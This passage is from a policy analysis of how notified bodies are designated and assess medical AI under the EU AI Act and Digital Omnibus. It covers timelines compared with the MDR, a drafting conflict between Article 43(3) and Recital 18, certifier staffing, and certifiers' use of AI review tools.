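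Supporters want device makers to have one main set of rules. BVMed argues that the MDR is already comprehensive and that lawmakers should build any AI requirements into it. DIHK (2026), the association of German chambers of industry and commerce, complains that the AI Act adds overlapping regulation for software. A single framework would spare companies from reconciling two sets of terms and documents. The claim of duplication is weaker than that argument, since each device already gets one combined assessment. In the Omnibus, EU lawmakers wrote that the AI Act addresses risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour without duplicating the product laws.

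Certifiers make a similar point. *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), by TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of the TÜV certification companies, examined twelve EU product laws. It found no AI-specific requirements in eleven of them and only partial ones in the machinery law, and concluded that taking products out of the AI Act would amount to deregulation. In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that a plan to take medical devices out was advancing with little notice alongside the MDR reform. Certifiers have an interest in more testing, but the point about missing AI requirements doesn't depend on that interest. The MDR can replace the AI Act's rules only once it contains equivalent ones.

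The move would change less for the Lyon company than either side implies. The same notified body would assess the same fracture tool under the MDR, so the number of files would stay the same. Notified bodies would no longer need a separate designation under the AI Act, though Osborne Clarke expects authorities to check their competence in AI when designating them for devices. That could shorten the designation queue considerably, but it would not train more AI specialists.

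How much assessment work would disappear depends on which AI requirements the Commission adds to the device rules. Its proposal gives it the power to add them later, but Osborne Clarke notes that their content is still open. Cars have been in Section B since the Act was adopted, yet Jacobs and colleagues found no timetable for adding AI requirements to vehicle law. Gilbert welcomes the move for devices but expects a "disorderly transition", and he singles out human oversight as a requirement that should not be left unresolved. If the move took effect before the new requirements did, a notified body could certify the fracture tool without anyone checking it against the AI Act's rules on training data or human oversight.

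## Whether notified bodies for AI will be ready in time

As long as medical devices stay in Section A, a notified body that wants to keep certifying products like the Lyon company's fracture tool must seek designation under the AI Act in addition to its MDR designation. It is unclear whether any body in Europe had an AI Act designation by early December 2026. Certifiers have announced only accreditations, which come a step before designation, and only for biometric systems. So the third premise looks right so far about designation being slow. But the Digital Omnibus lets some existing certifiers start AI work before they are designated, and how much that helps depends on a few sentences in the law that don't fit together well.

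### What a certifier has to show

A certifier applies to the notifying authority in its own country. Much of what it must prove under Article 31 of the Act, such as independence from the companies it assesses, is familiar from other product laws. The harder obligation is to always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kinds of AI system, the data behind them and the Act's requirements. BSI says the Act also goes beyond the sector laws in its demands on cybersecurity and coordination with other notified bodies.

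A notified body must also be able to run adequate tests itself if a provider's own tests don't satisfy it. Lawmakers kept this duty for medical devices and other Section A products, as BSI had asked. The duty is probably good for patients, but it makes designation harder to get, because a notified body needs people who can tell whether a set of X-rays is skewed, as well as people who can read a technical file.

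The preferred way to prove competence is accreditation, in which a national accreditation body attests that a certifier meets a recognised standard for its kind of work. For the AI Act's own assessment procedure, accreditation bodies prefer EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, but this preference is expert opinion and is not binding. According to Jacobs and colleagues, neither the EU nor any member state had fixed a standard for this procedure, so early applicants have had to guess what their authority will accept.

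Each notified body is designated only for certain types of AI. The Omnibus added a list of codes for these types, with eleven for products, three for biometric systems and eight for the underlying technology. To assess the fracture tool, a notified body would need the code for medical devices and the code for systems that process images and video. If the company later added a language model to draft the radiologist's report, the body would probably need the code for generative AI too. Under the MDR, the reason notified bodies gave most often for refusing an application was that the device fell outside their designation. A second set of codes could lead to more such refusals.

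### Authorities, codes and standards

Before a certifier could apply for designation, its country needed a notifying authority for the AI Act. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name one, along with a market surveillance authority to police products already on sale. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, counted nine member states that had designated both authorities, twelve where the position was only partly clear, and six that had designated neither. These figures may slightly overstate the delay for certifiers, since some of the twelve may have lacked only the market surveillance authority.

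Commission officials wanted member states to give the job of designating notified bodies for AI to the authorities that already supervise device certifiers, as Nada Alkhayat of the Commission's health department explained at a conference covered in RAPS's *Euro Convergence* (2025). The Omnibus makes the device authority the default for combined applications under the MDR and the AI Act. These authorities already exist and know the applicants, which should save time, but the first MDR designations under them took more than two years on average.

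The codes became law only in July 2026. The European Commission also planned guidelines on the competences applicants need and the designation procedure.

A certifier can be designated without harmonised standards, but assessors are harder to train when nobody has settled what they should check. Alkhayat hoped the standards would give enough clarity to train people and carry out assessments correctly. At the time of the conference, drafts on quality management and risk management had gone to a ballot, and more than a dozen standards were in preparation. A year later, lawmakers were still citing late standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. Team-NB expects assessments to be more complex without the standards.

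### Which certifiers have come forward

DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March 2026 that it was the first certifier accredited for biometric systems under the AI Act. The Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Two weeks later BSI announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three types. DEKRA describes itself as authorised to carry out conformity assessments, but under the Act that authority comes from designation, which neither company mentions.

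Still, biometrics looks better prepared than the rest of the field. Both companies had accreditation more than 20 months before the rules for biometric systems start to apply, and the market is small. It may shrink further once standards allow providers to assess themselves.

Medical devices matter more, and the best evidence on them is a figure from 2025. Koen Cobbaert of the manufacturer Philips, who moderated the panel at the RAPS conference, cited Team-NB as saying that only 20 of its 44 members were interested in designation under the AI Act. He took this as a sign of hesitation and expected the field to consolidate. The low interest worries device companies because they want to keep their current notified bodies. The AI and device requirements are assessed together, so a company whose notified body doesn't seek designation under the AI Act would presumably have to move its whole file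 to another one.

Twenty bodies might nevertheless be enough. Only 18 had an MDR designation in 2020, when they had to cover the whole range of devices, and AI devices are a fraction of that range. Whether 20 are enough depends largely on which bodies they are. BSI and TÜV SÜD, the first two bodies designated under the MDR, were preparing for the AI Act in 2025. The figure counts interested bodies, some of which may never apply. Others may have changed their minds since.

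Certifiers complained about hiring. Sarah Mathew, who leads BSI's work on AI regulation, said the company had been building up its capacity since March 2021, partly by recruiting AI experts as technical reviewers. But data scientists and machine-learning experts are expensive, and certifiers compete with many other companies to hire them. Mathew expected costs to rise. Marco Caproni of TÜV SÜD said his company hires software and AI specialists and then teaches them about medical devices. This widens the pool of candidates, but machine-learning engineers with no experience of clinical evaluations will need time to learn before they can review them.

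### From early 2027 to August 2028

In May 2026 Team-NB said that designation could begin only once the EU and the member states had adopted the necessary implementing rules, which might happen in early 2027 if legislators acted swiftly. That would leave less than two years to designate notified bodies and assess AI devices before the AI Act's rules apply. Team-NB complained that legislators had left almost two years "largely unused", and predicted bottlenecks and "a failed implementation of the AI Act" for medical devices.

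Team-NB has an interest in easier designation, but its forecast can be checked against the MDR's record. The table assumes that AI Act designation procedures open on 1 January 2027, the earliest date that fits the forecast, and that a certifier applies the same day. It shows when the certifier would be designated if the procedure took as long as it did under the MDR.

| MDR designations used for comparison | Time taken | AI Act designation | Compared with 2 August 2028 |
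|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest applicant | about 14 months | early March 2028 | 5 months before |
| Most recent successful applicants | 745 days | 15 January 2029 | over 5 months after |
| Bodies finished by December 2021 | 842 days | 22 April 2029 | almost 9 months after |
| Bodies finished by 2025 | 1,041 days | 7 November 2029 | 15 months after |

Only the fastest applicant would be designated by 2 August 2028. An applicant needing 842 days would have had to apply by 13 April 2026, almost three months before the EU adopted the Omnibus. Once designated, a notified body must still assess AI systems before it can certify them. If those assessments took a year or more, as they usually do for new MDR certificates, a body that was designated in March 2028 and began assessments only then would issue its first certificates in spring 2029 at the earliest.

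The AI Act procedure should be faster than the MDR's. It has no joint assessment by Commission and national experts. Once a national authority notifies an accredited certifier, the Commission and other countries have two weeks to object. Device certifiers can also reuse documents from their MDR designation, so authorities don't have to establish from scratch whether a certifier such as BSI is independent of its clients.

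The saving may be smaller than it sounds, because the slowest parts of the MDR procedure were the applicant's corrections and the national authority's decision, not the joint assessment. Both steps can still delay applicants under the AI Act. If they took as long as they did under the MDR, where their medians add up to 442 days, they alone would last until about mid-March 2028. A few well-prepared certifiers could probably be designated by August 2028, but most of the others probably could not.

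### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In the Omnibus, the European Union postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III systems and by 12 months for Annex I systems, but the extra time helps only if certifiers use it to build capacity. BSI warned in its paper on the Commission's draft that prolonged uncertainty could discourage investment and so delay that capacity. It was already spending money on AI expertise, which earns it nothing until the rules take effect. BSI objected in particular to making the start of the rules depend on the standards and asked for fixed dates, which the final law has.

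The Omnibus also tried to shorten the designation queue. A certifier can apply once and be assessed once for designation under both the AI Act and a sector law. A certifier already designated under several Section A laws, say for lifts and medical devices, has to apply only once under the AI Act. But the single application is available only where the sector law provides for one. BSI pointed out that the MDR does not, because it requires applicants to specify their activities under the MDR alone. Unless lawmakers change this in the MDR revision, medical-device certifiers, who most need the single application, cannot use it. They can still submit their existing certificates and documents in support of a separate application.

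BSI wanted authorities to treat AI as an extension of an existing designation. Authorities would accept independence and procedures as already proven and check only the AI skills and the new codes. The final text does not clearly prevent this, but it does not require it either, so practice could differ between countries.

The most important change is in Article 43(3), under which a notified body designated under a Section A law can assess high-risk AI in products covered by that law without waiting for an AI Act designation, provided the authority checked its independence, impartiality, integrity and staff competence when designating it under that law. The original Act already contained a similar power. The Omnibus added that such bodies "shall apply for designation" under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

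Under Recital 18 of the Omnibus, by contrast, the power itself lasts "for 18 months from 27 July 2026", until late January 2028. The difference is serious because the rules for medical AI apply only from 2 August 2028. If the recital is right, the power expires six months before anyone is required to have the assessment it allows.

Suppose the Lyon company's notified body applies for AI designation in December 2027 and its authority takes 14 months to decide. The company hopes to launch a new version of the fracture tool in September 2028 that is different enough to need a full assessment. Under the article's wording, the notified body has applied in time and can probably keep assessing the tool while it waits, but under the recital's wording, it has to stop in January 2028 and cannot resume until February 2029. In that case, the company would need another certifier that was already designated,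 and there may be very few.

The article should prevail over the recital, whose version would also make the interim power nearly pointless for medical devices. The phrase about 18 months may be a careless summary of the deadline for applying. But the article doesn't state that a body may continue while its application is pending, or what happens to its unfinished assessments if the authority rejects the application. The new annex with the codes also states that "only" bodies designated under the AI Act may carry out conformity assessments, which, taken literally, would rule out any interim power.

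It is also unclear who has to apply. The article seems to cover every notified body under a Section A law, including the many that never assess an AI product. Recital 18 refers to bodies that "aim to assess" high-risk AI, which is more sensible and would exempt Team-NB members with less interest in AI. Under the recital, bodies can also apply at any time, even after the 18 months. Late applicants would presumably lose the interim power but could still be designated.

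BSI had seen part of this problem in the draft. It asked what activities sector bodies could perform during the 18 months, and whether an authority could still insist on a full designation in that time. Neither point is clear in the final text. BSI also feared that a fixed deadline would push certifiers to rush their applications.

Its strongest objection concerns the condition about competent staff. When authorities designated BSI and the others under the MDR, they checked whether staff could assess medical devices, but not whether they could assess AI under the AI Act, which didn't exist yet. A strict reading of the condition would therefore exclude almost every device certifier and make the interim power of little use. The final article treats the existing notification as the evidence of competence, which suggests a more generous reading. Under that reading, the designation queue would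 mostly disappear for now, but notified bodies could certify medical AI before any authority had examined their ability to do so. The EU will struggle to have enough capacity by August 2028 if authorities check that ability first.

### Experience, spare staff and AI tools

The strongest reason for optimism is that Europe already has notified bodies with relevant experience. Almost all of the 51 with an MDR designation are allowed to assess software, and Team-NB noted in its October 2025 letter that notified bodies already certify AI applications under the supervision of national authorities. But most certifiers also had long experience in 2017 and still waited years for an MDR designation, so experience alone doesn't shorten the wait. Under the AI Act, however, they may be allowed to work while they wait.

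Experience with software also covers only part of the work. HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026) notes the same 51 bodies but still describes a bottleneck, because they must demonstrate additional competences to be designated under the AI Act. BSI lists data governance, bias, logging and human oversight among the new areas. An assessor who has spent ten years checking that infusion-pump software doesn't crash may never have had to judge whether a training set includes enough data from children.

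The spare capacity that notified bodies reported in 2024 is weaker evidence that they will be ready. They have since cut staff, and their surplus staff were not necessarily AI specialists, who were hard to hire even when other assessors were short of work. Still, the argument about staffing is less secure than the one about designation. Certifiers can hire ahead of demand, as they did after 2021, if they trust the dates. Medical AI needs a limited number of specialists, and the large certifiers have been recruiting them for years.

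AI may also speed up the reviews themselves. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reported from a conference in Lisbon on two notified bodies' approaches. TÜV SÜD has an internal system called IDAS, trained on documents that manufacturers volunteered. It checks whether a file is complete, compares blocks of text for consistency and looks for references to the right standards. GMED, a French notified body, first built an online portal that handles applications from registration to certificate, and is now considering where to add AI. It is discussing how to read manufacturers' data without moving it out of their systems.

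These uses are modest, but incomplete files held up MDR certification for years, and a program that finds a missing test report on the first day could save a round of questions. The gain is limited because notified bodies accounted for only 42% of MDR certification time. If AI halved that time and nothing else changed, certification would take about a fifth less time. Manufacturers can use the same tools to prepare better files, which might save more.

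AI might also slow assessments down. Erik Vollebregt, who moderated the Lisbon panel, said he can tell when auditors have started using AI because their questions become more polished "and also more prolific". More questions may catch more faults, but each one needs an answer. Manufacturers who write with AI could also submit longer files.

The law limits how much of their work certifiers can hand over to AI. Current models can read and cross-reference a technical file, but qualified people at the notified body must approve every finding and make the decision. In Vollebregt's words, the system rests on the "qualification of people and not qualification of AI models". The German accreditation body, DAkkS, published a joint bulletin with its British counterpart on how existing accreditation requirements apply to AI. Adopting AI for conformity assessment counts as a significant change, which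 accredited certifiers must report in good time.

Faster reviews would shorten only the wait for certificates. A certifier with excellent software must still wait for its notifying authority to assess it, and officials there have their own files to review. Vollebregt knew of at least three authorities developing AI tools, but his example was market surveillance, which concerns products already on sale.
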